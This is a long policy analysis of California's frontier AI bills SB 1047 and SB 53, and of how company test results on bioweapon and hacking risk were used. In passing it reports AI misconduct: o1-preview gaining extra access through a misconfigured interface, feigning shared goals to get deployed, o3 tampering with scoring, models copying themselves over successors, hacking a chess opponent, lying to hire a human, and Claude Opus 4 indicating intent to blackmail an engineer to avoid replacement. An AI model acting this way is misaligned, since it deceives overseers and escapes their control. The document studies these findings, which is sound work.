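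These comparisons set a model working alone against a person working alone, so they also do not measure uplift. OpenAI came closer when it gave six biologists a week with o1-preview. All six thought it more useful than the internet alone, and two thought it significantly helpful for finding information they would not have found online. Those two biologists' answer is relevant to SB 1047, which excluded information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. OpenAI described the exercise as a test of how well experts performed with and without the model, but it published only the experts' opinions, with no scores and no control group.

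Results on the question sets were mixed. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 17 points on laboratory protocols. With 108 questions, that is about 2.7 standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On gene cloning, it showed no improvement. The last set, which OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, covers things people learn only by trying a procedure or by knowing others in the field. OpenAI wrote that the new models had "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o on this set, but o1-preview led by 2.4 points, and the version with safety training had no lead.

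This pattern fits OpenAI's distinction between experts and novices. An expert can use a better written protocol, while a novice most needs the practical knowledge on which the models had barely improved. But OpenAI had not tested any novices, and the LessWrong post objected that the results did not clearly rule out meaningful help for them. Outside scientists who examined the models for OpenAI also wrote that o1-preview could explain biological protocols in a way "comprehensive enough for novices".

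A novice who can follow an explanation may still be unable to perform the procedure. The laboratory trial published in 2026 gives OpenAI's reasoning some support, because most beginners failed even with newer models. OpenAI's statement about novices was a reasonable inference, but nobody had checked it by September 2024, when OpenAI was still developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

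The released models were safer than the research versions, but it is hard to tell by how much. They consistently refused to answer questions about some stages of making a biological weapon. Testers with expertise in international security found that the models either refused the most serious requests for help with attacks or answered too poorly to help an attacker. However, when testers used automated methods to get around refusals on a range of harmful topics, o1-preview resisted only 44 percent of the time and o1-mini 15 percent.

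### The hacking tests

OpenAI also gave the models more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, with 12 attempts at each and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt.

| Share of challenges solved | High school | University | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, near-final version | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final version | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |

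OpenAI rated both models low risk for cybersecurity because they did not improve enough on earlier models at exploiting real vulnerabilities. The final version of o1-preview solved almost three times as many professional-level challenges as the near-final version OpenAI used for most of its tests. OpenAI reported the difference and kept the rating, but the difference shows how much a late change to a model can affect the results of a safety test.

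The models did better on professional challenges than on university ones partly because they found shortcuts that the organisers had not foreseen. The professional set was also larger and more varied. o1-preview's score of 7.3 percent does not mean that it was worse at hacking than GPT-4o, which had solved 12.5 percent of the professional challenges in *Cybench*, because OpenAI used different challenges. Above high-school level, OpenAI kept only those that took at least two steps and could not be solved with a textbook example.

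One success shows a skill that a solve rate does not measure. The challenge's server had failed to start, so the research version of o1-preview searched the network and found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test. It used the interface to start a new copy of the challenge that printed the flag. OpenAI considered this harmless and similar to a system administrator's ordinary troubleshooting, but also saw elements of "power seeking" because the model had acquired extra access to reach its goal.

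Outside testers had little time to look for abilities that OpenAI had missed. METR received o1-preview on 3 September and finished on 9 September, three days before the release. It found that the new models did no better at acting on their own than the best public model. However, it could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities and thought its results underestimated those abilities.

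In December, after the veto, OpenAI (2024) published a system card for the full o1 model. OpenAI still rated the CBRN risk as medium, but it had changed how it ran the hacking tests, so the hacking scores in the two cards are not directly comparable.

### How supporters used the rating

Firstpost's headline, *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024), contradicts the system card, since OpenAI had found only that the models could help experts plan. Firstpost also reported that Yoshua Bengio had connected o1's rating with the case for SB 1047.

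A modest version of the inference attributed to Bengio is sound. One developer had found that a dangerous ability was growing, which is a reason to make sure that every developer looks for it. The rating does not show that o1 could cause a critical harm, and OpenAI's explanation of the rating suggests that it could not. The rating also did not change Bengio's mind about the bill. He had already called SB 1047 a "crucial, light touch and measured first step" in August, in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024).

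While the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, Bengio told Business Insider there was "good reason to believe" that models could become better at scheming, meaning deliberately and secretly cheating. He wanted action to prevent a loss of human control. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found that o1-preview sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals so that they would release it. Apollo had strongly prompted the model to pursue a goal whatever it took, and did not believe the model could scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe. These results are more relevant to the bill's clause about crimes by a model itself than to weapons.

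William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, described the rating to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 17 September. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) calls o1 "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk". Saunders explained that it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. That description follows OpenAI's wording closely, omitting only the judgement that the risk was limited. The word "first" is harder to support, because OpenAI's scale covers only its own models and its January trial had already found a possible mild uplift from GPT-4.

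Saunders argued that developers might miss such an ability without rigorous testing, and he accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting release ahead of rigour. He did not present the finding as proof that o1 was dangerous. He had resigned in February, according to the biography read out at the hearing and printed in Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, so his comments about o1 were presumably based on the published card. METR's short testing period is consistent with his complaint but does not show that OpenAI missed anything.

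In his testimony, Saunders called for outside testing before and after release, with shared results, and supported a federal proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. His written statement did not mention SB 1047, although in an August letter he and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, had urged the Legislature and Newsom to approve it (Saunders and Kokotajlo 2024).

OpenAI, which had opposed the bill in August, came closest to giving an opponent's reply. It told Business Insider that o1-preview was safe under the Preparedness Framework and rated medium on a "cautious scale". This addressed the claim that o1 was too dangerous to release, but supporters were mainly arguing that the state should require such tests. OpenAI had written the framework itself and could change it, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General enforce a developer's safety protocol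 in court.

### Newsom's objections

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) names no AI model and cites no test result, so it does not show whether he considered the o1 card. He objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He presented a choice between setting a threshold based on cost and computation and evaluating a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

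This objection is at least as good a reason to add small models to the bill as to drop the large ones. A law that requires testing for only some dangerous models is still useful, unless it makes people less careful or its burdens outweigh its benefits.

The choice Newsom presented was also partly false. SB 1047 used size to decide which models developers had to test and risk to decide which they could release. A state that wants to evaluate actual risks has to choose which of many thousands of models to evaluate, and developers can at least measure computation before training ends. But Newsom was right that the bill treated size as more than a reason to test, because its security and audit duties applied to every model above the threshold, even one that tests had found harmless.

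The o1 release gave Newsom's objection some support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42* quoted OpenAI's finding that o1 performed better the longer it spent thinking about a problem. SB 1047 counted the computation used to train a model but not the computation used to answer questions, so a developer could make a model more capable without bringing it closer to the bill's threshold. OpenAI did not publish how much computation it had used to train o1, so the public could not tell whether the bill would have covered this model, the first from OpenAI with a medium CBRN rating.

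Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored how people use a model. He wrote that it did not consider whether a system operated in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The objection makes sense for many harms, because a model that screens job applicants or controls equipment in a power station needs checks that a model summarising emails does not.

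Judging risk by where a model is used works much less well for weapons and cyberattacks. Somebody planning a biological attack would use an ordinary chatbot at home, which is not a high-risk environment by any usual definition. OpenAI had released o1-preview to ChatGPT users, and the same model that helped a user with homework could help an expert plan something dangerous. The risk of such misuse depends on what the model can do, who can get access to it and how well it refuses dangerous requests.

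### Rejecting the bill but not the risk

Newsom disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve." He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

In his veto message, Newsom used the phrase "actual risks" to contrast a system's risks with its size. The subtitle of *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024), a summary by the law firm Orrick, calls the bill non-responsive to "actual risks", which could suggest instead that he considered catastrophic risk unreal. Orrick had a better reason to think that Newsom preferred to regulate familiar harms, since the AI bills he signed that month dealt with problems such as election deepfakes and copies of actors' voices and faces. He described those bills as addressing "specific, known risks".

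Newsom ruled out waiting for a disaster, so the evidence he wanted had to include tests and forecasts. Lofgren's request for "empirical data" had left open whether these would count. Both preferred rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase in her August letter and his veto message, but neither explained what would demonstrate a risk that had not yet caused harm.

Some supporters thought the veto message contradicted itself. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had written "Safety protocols must be adopted" while vetoing a bill whose main effect was to make developers adopt and follow them. Newsom could have answered that he wanted protocols for a different set of models, but he did not say which ones.

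Wiener responded on the California State Senate website that the veto message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis absurd, because leading AI experts had helped to write it. Their involvement shows that the drafters knew the subject, but it does not identify the measurements behind the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

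### What evidence would have met his demand

Newsom wrote that California should not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define the term, but it most naturally means a study of how quickly dangerous abilities are growing and where they are likely to lead. To justify SB 1047's threshold, such a study would have needed the same things Wiener's extrapolation needed: consistent tests across several models, figures for the computation used to train them, and an estimate of the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

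The o1 card supplied part of the first element, because OpenAI had given GPT-4o and o1-preview many of the same tests and released them about four months apart. But a forecast based on these two models depends heavily on the test. If the score on laboratory protocols had kept rising at the same rate, it would have reached 100 percent in about six more months. The score on gene cloning had not changed, so the same method predicts no progress on that test.

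OpenAI provided nothing for the second element, because it published no computation figures. If anything, o1-mini's results complicate the assumption that danger grows with size, since it beat o1-preview on ease of laboratory work and received the same CBRN rating. On the third element, OpenAI gave a judgement without a number, and did not say what score would have raised the rating to high or how far the models were from helping a novice.

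A lawmaker could therefore have cited the card to support mandatory testing, since one developer's tests had found a meaningful change within months. The card was much weaker support for the exact threshold. It also gave little support for keeping a model off the market, because OpenAI itself considered the risk limited.

The governor had no way to check OpenAI's scores, so evidence from independent testers would have been more useful to him. In one example that appeared after the veto, the US AI Safety Institute tested the full o1 model on 40 public hacking challenges. According to NIST, o1 solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models tested. Similar comparisons over several years that included each model's training computation would be close to what Newsom described, at least for hacking.

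Supporters could hardly have submitted such an analysis by September 2024. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he would work with outside experts to develop one (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024), which suggests he recognised that it did not yet exist. SB 1047's rules on recording tests would have produced some of the missing data, and a narrower bill could have kept those rules without the ban on release.

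## The governor's expert report of 2025

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis", he asked three people to help California develop a better policy: Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation. Their working group released a draft report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that evidence of risks from CBRN weapons had grown in the three months between the draft and the final version. They relied mainly on AI companies' statements about their own models. Most of these statements were forecasts or precautions, and none was a finding that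 a model could enable a novice to make a weapon.

### Mandate and method

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers. In December 2024, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) had set out a plan to publish a draft, collect comments and finish by the summer. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks. Stoica had opposed the bill, according to All Global News' *AI Safety Laws*. The public sent more than 60 responses, and the California Governor's Office (2025) said the final version took them into account. The writers did not argue for or against any bill.

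The California Governor's Office announced the draft in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), promising an "empirical, science-based analysis" of frontier models. The group mostly reviewed published research. It did not compare many models on the same tests and project the results forward, as Newsom had seemed to request in his veto message.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence-based policy should take account of predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. Lofgren had asked for "empirical data" without saying whether such material counted, and the governor's advisers now said that it did. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. But physicists can predict a nuclear explosion because they understand how it works.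 Bommasani and colleagues called current methods of evaluating AI "nascent and ad hoc", so predictions based on them deserve much less confidence.

The group's main historical cases were the internet, tobacco and energy. Studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger while the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. In energy, a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

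These cases are good evidence that companies can know about a danger long before the public does, but they are not evidence about whether an AI model can help somebody make a weapon. The group also chose cases in which the danger proved real, as it did in its shorter examples of pesticides, building codes and seat belts, so they cannot show how often a feared danger turns out to be imaginary.

Some commenters objected that AI companies had been more open than tobacco or oil companies, because they publish system cards and safety policies. Bommasani and colleagues replied that they did not mean to suggest that AI companies had the same motives. The objection has some force, since the AI companies had published the warnings that the group went on to cite, but it does not resolve the worry about results the companies did not publish.

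### What the June version added

The group's main recommendations were already in the March draft, which was 41 pages long according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*, a short reaction from the advocacy group TCAI, listed transparency, outside verification of companies' claims, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of harmful incidents. All Global News reported that the group considered the evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons inconclusive.

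Some commenters thought the draft did not reflect the latest evidence of risk, and the writers added several paragraphs on that evidence. They wrote that evidence of CBRN risks "for novices" and of models escaping human control had grown "even since the release of the draft". The table lists what they cited on weapons and cyberattacks.

| Evidence cited in June | When it appeared | Kind of evidence |
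|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "medium" ratings for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy | February 2025 | Rating |
| Anthropic's statement that its next model might need stronger safeguards | February 2025 | Forecast |
| OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices | February 2025, repeated in April | Judgement and forecast |
| o3's performance against expert virologists | After the draft | Test result |
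| Google's early-warning alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro | After the draft | Forecast |
| Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and examples of what the model could do | May 2025 | Precaution and test observations |

Half of these items were public in some form before the draft came out. OpenAI noted in April that it had already made the "on the cusp" judgement in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February. The older items can support a claim that evidence had grown since the veto, but not that it had grown since March.

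The medium CBRN rating was not new either, because OpenAI had given o1-preview the same rating in September 2024. The change was in cybersecurity, which OpenAI had rated low for o3-mini in January 2025.

Bommasani and colleagues also kept some much more cautious language. They listed AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among the risks with "unclear but growing" evidence, following an international scientific report led by Bengio, and they called the overall evidence inconclusive. They wrote that some experts thought such harms were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. A reader could therefore quote the report to argue either that the evidence was growing or that it was inconclusive. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* repeated the claim that evidence of CBRN risks had grown since March,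 but omitted the words "for novices", the part of the claim that the tests supported least.

### OpenAI's "on the cusp" judgement

OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April with a joint system card. The models belonged to the same series as o1 but could also browse the web and run code. OpenAI rated them under a new version of its Preparedness Framework, in which a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI decided that neither model had reached High. As it had with o1, it judged that the models could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat, and it added that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of the High level.

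The card describes four biology tests.

| Test | Human benchmark | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on five stages of a biological attack, from idea to release | None given | Above 20% at every stage, for versions trained not to refuse |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions, multiple choice | Average of 40% | Above the average |
| 108 questions on correcting a failed laboratory protocol, written answers | Median of 42% and consensus of 54%, from 19 scientists with doctorates | All below 54%; only a version of o3 with web access and no refusals beat 42% |
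| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80th percentile of 63% and consensus of 80%, from scientists with doctorates | Above 63%, but not above 80% |

The two multiple-choice tests are poor evidence of how close o3 was to the High level, because much weaker models had also beaten the human benchmarks. GPT-4o, whose CBRN risk OpenAI had rated low, scored above the human average on the virology questions. It had also scored 66.7 percent in September on what appears to be the same tacit-knowledge test.

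The protocol test is more informative because OpenAI had made it harder. In September, o1-preview had correctly answered 74.5 percent of 108 multiple-choice questions about protocols. When OpenAI removed the answer options from questions of this kind, the newer models scored below the expert consensus. Recognising a correct answer in a list is easier than producing one unaided, as someone with a failed experiment has to do.

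OpenAI used o1-preview to grade the long answers, after checking its grades against a biosecurity expert's. The company thought this test would soon stop distinguishing between models. The public versions of o3 and o4-mini consistently refused to answer the questions about planning an attack.

No novices took part in any of the four tests, although the High level is defined by whether a model can help novices. To reach its "on the cusp" conclusion from these scores, OpenAI had to assume that a model with expert-level answers would help a beginner who may not know what to ask or how to put the answer into practice. That is plausible, but the tests did not measure it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company was still investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless substitute tasks. Other researchers published such a trial in 2026, using models from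 mid-2025, and found no significant benefit.

### Beating 94 percent of virologists

Bommasani and colleagues found progress in biology "especially striking". Their first example was that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. This figure is o3's rank among the experts, not the share of questions it answered correctly. Bommasani and colleagues took the figure from a separate paper rather than from OpenAI's system card.

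A model could beat nearly all virologists on one test while most versions of it trailed the median scientist on OpenAI's protocol questions because the tests covered different subjects and used different experts. A model's ranking also depends on how well the humans do. The average human score on OpenAI's virology questions was only 40 percent, so a model could beat many people while getting half the answers wrong.

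The result matters for weapons risk because a group without a virologist might now get better advice on some laboratory problems from a model than from most of the specialists it could have recruited. But the result, like OpenAI's comparisons of o1 with human experts, does not measure uplift.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described tests that would come closer. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) cautions that evaluations differ greatly in the strength of evidence they provide. The forum suggests testing whether a model helps novices carry out laboratory protocols if experts think laboratory skill is their main obstacle. A fuller test would have novices with and without a model work through a simulation of an attack's core steps. The virology result belongs to an earlier stage, because it shows that a model has knowledge novices might be able to use.

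### Google's alert and OpenAI's hacking tests

Google's alert concerned cyberattacks. The company had defined a "critical capability level" for a model that could significantly assist high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed a lower threshold that Google had set to give early warning, and Google thought a revised model could reach the critical level within a few months.

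Bommasani and colleagues quoted the alert but not the scores behind it, so a legislator could not tell how far the model had passed the threshold or on which tasks. Developers also set an early-warning threshold so that a model crosses it before becoming dangerous, and Google described reaching the critical level as a possibility.

Google's definition of its critical level, a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack, is useful because it concerns marginal risk. To test whether a model had reached that level, a tester would have to estimate the cost of an entire attack with and without the model. In the 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 had cut the cost of one step of an attack by less than threefold.

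OpenAI's April card had more detailed evidence on hacking, but Bommasani and colleagues quoted only its biology findings. In capture-the-flag challenges, with 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 89 percent at high-school level, 68 percent at university level and 59 percent at professional level. Seven months earlier, the final version of o1-preview had solved 7.3 percent at professional level. OpenAI had changed its testing methods in between, which may explain part of the increase, but it also credited better tool use and the ability to work for longer.

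OpenAI then tested whether the models could carry out an attack with several linked steps on a simulated online shop. Each model started with access to one machine and had to find an administrator's password, break into the web server and steal data from cloud storage. The shop's weaknesses were of known types, but OpenAI did not tell the models where they were. No model succeeded unaided or with a rough plan as a hint, but o3 and o4-mini often succeeded when OpenAI gave them part of the attack code.

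OpenAI ran 30 trials of each version of this test. Even if all 30 failed, the true success rate could still be just under 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and an attacker with 12 tries at that rate would succeed at least once about 70 percent of the time. The test was good evidence that the models could not do this reliably, but weaker evidence that they could not do it at all.

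Pattern Labs, a security company that tested o3 for OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs thought it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The models' hacking ability was growing quickly when the governor's experts finished their report, but the detailed tests did not yet show a model completing a realistic attack alone. Less than a year later, the British AI Security Institute recorded a model doing so in its own simulation.

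### Anthropic's precaution

In February 2025, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that the successor to its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model would need stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. Anthropic's policy then required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use CBRN weapons. In May, Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) attributed the decision to the model's potential to help spread biological and nuclear threats.

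Bommasani and colleagues misstated the reason when they wrote that Anthropic "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", which literally means that the safeguards might have been unnecessary. They evidently meant that Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed them.

Even when worded correctly, this does not show that Claude Opus 4 could help somebody make a weapon. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, but its developer is confident ruling out danger only below 50. If the last model scored 48 and a new one scores 52, the developer can no longer rule out danger, although the new model is hardly more capable. Without the scores and the rule, an outsider cannot distinguish that case from one in which the new model scored 79.

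Being unable to rule out a danger can still justify a precaution, and SB 1047's March 2024 text would probably have required a developer in Anthropic's position to take one. But saying that a danger can't be ruled out is a much weaker reply to someone like Lofgren, who wanted the danger demonstrated first.

In their passage on growing evidence, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that Claude Opus 4 had helped users find biological knowledge with both peaceful and military uses and "source nuclear-grade uranium". They did not say how well the same users would have done with a search engine, or whether anyone had obtained uranium. Anthropic had also run an uplift trial on weapons planning, which the passage did not mention.

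### Companies grading their own models

Most of the tests that Bommasani and colleagues cited were designed or commissioned by the companies that sold the models. A low rating spares a company the cost of extra safeguards, but a high one can serve as advertising, so it is hard to guess which way any bias runs.

OpenAI placed o3 and o4-mini "on the cusp" of High but still below it, so its policy did not require the formal report on safeguards that a High rating would have triggered. OpenAI added protections against misuse anyway, and there is no sign in its scores that it manipulated the rating. But OpenAI alone decided what the results meant, and it had still not published a score at which a model would be rated High.

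OpenAI let the American and British government institutes test the models before release. METR, the Berkeley nonprofit, had 15 days with early versions of o3 and o4-mini, compared with less than a week for o1-preview. It did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it warned that tests of a finished model provide only limited assurance. o3 tried to cheat in about 1 percent of its attempts at tasks. On one task, where it had to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

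Cheating of this kind can inflate a score if nobody notices it. A model might also hide its abilities. Bommasani and colleagues cited new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, and warned that tests could underestimate the harm a model might do in use. An honest developer could then publish a falsely reassuring result.

### Transparency and outside testing

Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". They wanted developers to publish their safety practices and test results, including how much time and access outside testers had and whether the developer had paid them. They cited a 2024 index in which 14 large developers averaged 47 percent for transparency about risks and 31 percent for transparency about efforts to reduce those risks.

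The expert group also wanted independent researchers to be able to test models without the developer's approval. Many companies' terms of service prohibited such research, so a researcher who exposed a flaw risked losing access or facing legal action. The group supported a "safe harbor", a legal protection that computer security researchers already have in some circumstances.

These proposals would help with the problem of companies evaluating themselves, and they do not require agreement on how large the danger is. Anthropic, whose tests the group cited, welcomed the draft and called transparency a potentially "low-cost, high-impact" way to improve the evidence. A critic of SB 1047 who thought the risk was imaginary could also support publication, expecting the results to show little danger.

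But an independent tester who uses the same multiple-choice questions will face the same limits. Commenters told the group that outside evaluation of AI was immature and lacked agreed standards. Testers with a right to test a model would also still need funding for a laboratory study of novices.

The group also recommended that developers report harmful incidents to the government. The state would probably learn more about hacking than about biological weapons from these reports, because a change in the number or sophistication of small cyberattacks could be an early sign of a larger one.

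The experts thought training computation alone should not decide which models a law covers, though it might work best as an easy first filter. They thought thresholds based on tests of dangerous abilities would better fit the purpose of a safety law, but they were unsure which tests were trustworthy enough. They used companies' test results to argue for more disclosure, but were not yet willing to let those results determine a developer's legal duties.

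### OpenAI's move to "High"

The day after the final report appeared, Axios published an interview with Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems. He expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level for biology, according to Fortune (2025). He worried more about people reproducing threats that experts already understood than about entirely new ones. He also told Axios that systems for catching dangerous requests would need "near perfection", because even one error in 100,000 would be too many.

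OpenAI made its first High designation for biology in July 2025, three months after saying its models were on the cusp of that level. This fits its forecast, but OpenAI both made the forecast and judged whether it had come true. The designation marked a change in how OpenAI assessed its models and in the safeguards it thought they needed, but it did not provide the missing evidence about novices in a laboratory.

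This kind of self-assessment had become normal in the industry. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The companies define their risk levels differently. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns novices and known biological threats, Anthropic's ASL-3 covered all CBRN weapons and people with basic technical training, and Google's alert marked a point below its critical level for cyberattacks. A legislator who saw these three companies issue warnings in the same few months could conclude that all three companies' models were improving, but not that the models were equally dangerous.

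## SB 53: test results in the committee analysis and the final text

Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the recommendations of the governor's experts. When the Assembly's privacy committee heard the new version on 16 July, its staff cited Google's and OpenAI's warnings about their own models to justify a new duty for developers to disclose their capability thresholds. The signed law contains a weaker version of this duty. By the time it was signed, the Legislature had also narrowed the bill's cyberattack clause so much that it no longer covered the danger Google had warned about.

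### The evidence dilemma

The committee's July analysis opened with an argument from the international scientific report led by Bengio. Precautions based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if a government waits for strong evidence and AI abilities then jump suddenly, it may be too late to prepare. Staff called this the "evidence dilemma" and thought Newsom had raised the same problem when he vetoed SB 1047.

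Staff listed deepfakes, biased decisions, privacy violations and lost jobs as harms that had already happened. They described widespread harm from malicious users, or from loss of human control over AI, as "less-established" and "more speculative". In August 2024, by contrast, Wiener had called such risks "well-documented".

The dilemma is a reason to prefer measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce evidence, and staff presented SB 53 as one. It is not by itself a reason to regulate, because each side has drawbacks. The Assembly's floor analysis in September estimated that the Office of Emergency Services, which would receive incident reports, might spend a few million dollars a year. At $3 million a year in total state spending, the law would break even if it lowered the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points. Including companies' own costs would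 raise the reduction needed, though several large developers already published much of what the bill required.

### Marginal risk in the committee's analysis

Staff then asked whether there was "an evidentiary basis to believe that such harms could occur" because of a frontier model. The governor's experts had advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, and staff adopted that standard.

Committee staff wrote that each of the bill's four "dangerous capabilities" would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. The four are giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, conducting or assisting in a cyberattack, committing serious crimes with little human intervention, and evading the control of a developer or user. Their weapons example was a hypothetical model that guides someone in making an unknown pathogen. They wrote that a large cyberattack had once required a skilled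 computer scientist, whereas a frontier model could write malicious code and find weaknesses by itself. They also argued that models could commit crimes or escape control in new ways because the models need little or no human prompting.

These are reasons to expect some marginal risk, but staff offered no measurement of it. Their case was strongest for hacking, since models had exploited real weaknesses in experiments since 2024, but they cited only a page of the international report. Their general claim also fits parts of the list badly, because theft and extortion have never required expert knowledge. A model might let someone commit thousands of such crimes at once, but staff did not make that argument.

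The strongest experimental evidence in the analysis concerned loss of control. Staff described four experiments on it, compared with one each for biological weapons (the MIT classroom exercise) and chemical weapons (the toxic-molecule experiment). GPT-4 claimed to be visually impaired when it tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that kept bots off a website. A model due for replacement copied itself over its successor. Other models cheated at chess by hacking the opposing program. In a test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic let the model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and staff wrote that it "blackmailed the engineer".

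Staff acknowledged that all this had happened in research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the risk. The experiments show that models sometimes act against their developers' wishes when researchers set up a conflict, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use or whether a model that did so could cause $1 billion of damage.

In the committee's revised analysis of 11 September, staff corrected the blackmail sentence to say that the model had "indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer". They left the passage on the MIT exercise unchanged, including its mistaken claim that chatbots had generated detailed protocols.

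### From company warnings to a disclosure duty

Committee staff took two findings from the governor's expert report, Google's early-warning alert about cyberattacks and OpenAI's "on the cusp" statement about biological threats, but did not use them as proof that the models were dangerous. They noted that both companies had reported how close their models were to a threshold, while the bill asked developers only about their testing procedures.

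This was a better use of the warnings than treating them as evidence of a coming attack. Readers learn little about a company's models from the fact that it runs biology tests. If they also know which result would make the company add safeguards, they can ask how close a model has come to that result and whether the company then did what it had promised. The argument holds even if both forecasts were wrong, because it depends only on developers using thresholds to make decisions.

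Wiener agreed to the amendment, which would have required developers to publish their thresholds, explain how they would tell whether a model had reached one, and say what they would do if it had. Developers would also have had to report to the Attorney General the first time a model reached a threshold. The signed law, in AGORA's copy, keeps the general idea but drops much of the detail.

| | Committee amendments, July 2025 | Signed law |
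|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Describe them "in specific detail", with the action each one triggers | Describe how the developer "approaches" defining and assessing them, and applying safeguards |
| When releasing a model | Disclose whether it has reached a threshold, with test results and the reasoning behind them | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Outside testers | Disclose their time, access and independence, and any limits on what they may reveal | Disclose the extent of their involvement |
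| Repeating the tests | State how far outsiders can reproduce them | No requirement |
| First time a model reaches a threshold | Report within 15 days | No separate report |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |

Under the final wording, a developer could probably describe a level such as OpenAI's "High" without publishing the score that would put a model at that level.

Staff also expected too much from their own amendment. They wrote that outside experts could test models against the published thresholds "to verify the accuracy of the developers' reports". To do that, an outsider would need the test questions, the scoring method and often a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, but the amendment did not require developers to provide any of these.

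The dropped duty to report when a model reaches a threshold matters most for models that a developer uses internally before release. The committee's version would have required developers to tell the state within 15 days. The law instead requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. If a model reached a threshold the day after one summary, the state might not learn of it for three months.

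The audits would have improved the evidence less than staff suggested by comparing unaudited developers to students marking their own exams. An auditor would have checked whether a company had followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to tell, but would not have had to judge whether the company had chosen good tests.

### How the definition of catastrophic risk changed

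The committee changed the definition of catastrophic risk in July, and the Legislature narrowed it further in amendments dated 5 September. According to the committee's September analysis, the later changes were meant "to address opposition concerns".

| | Text of 8 July | Committee amendments, 16 July | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
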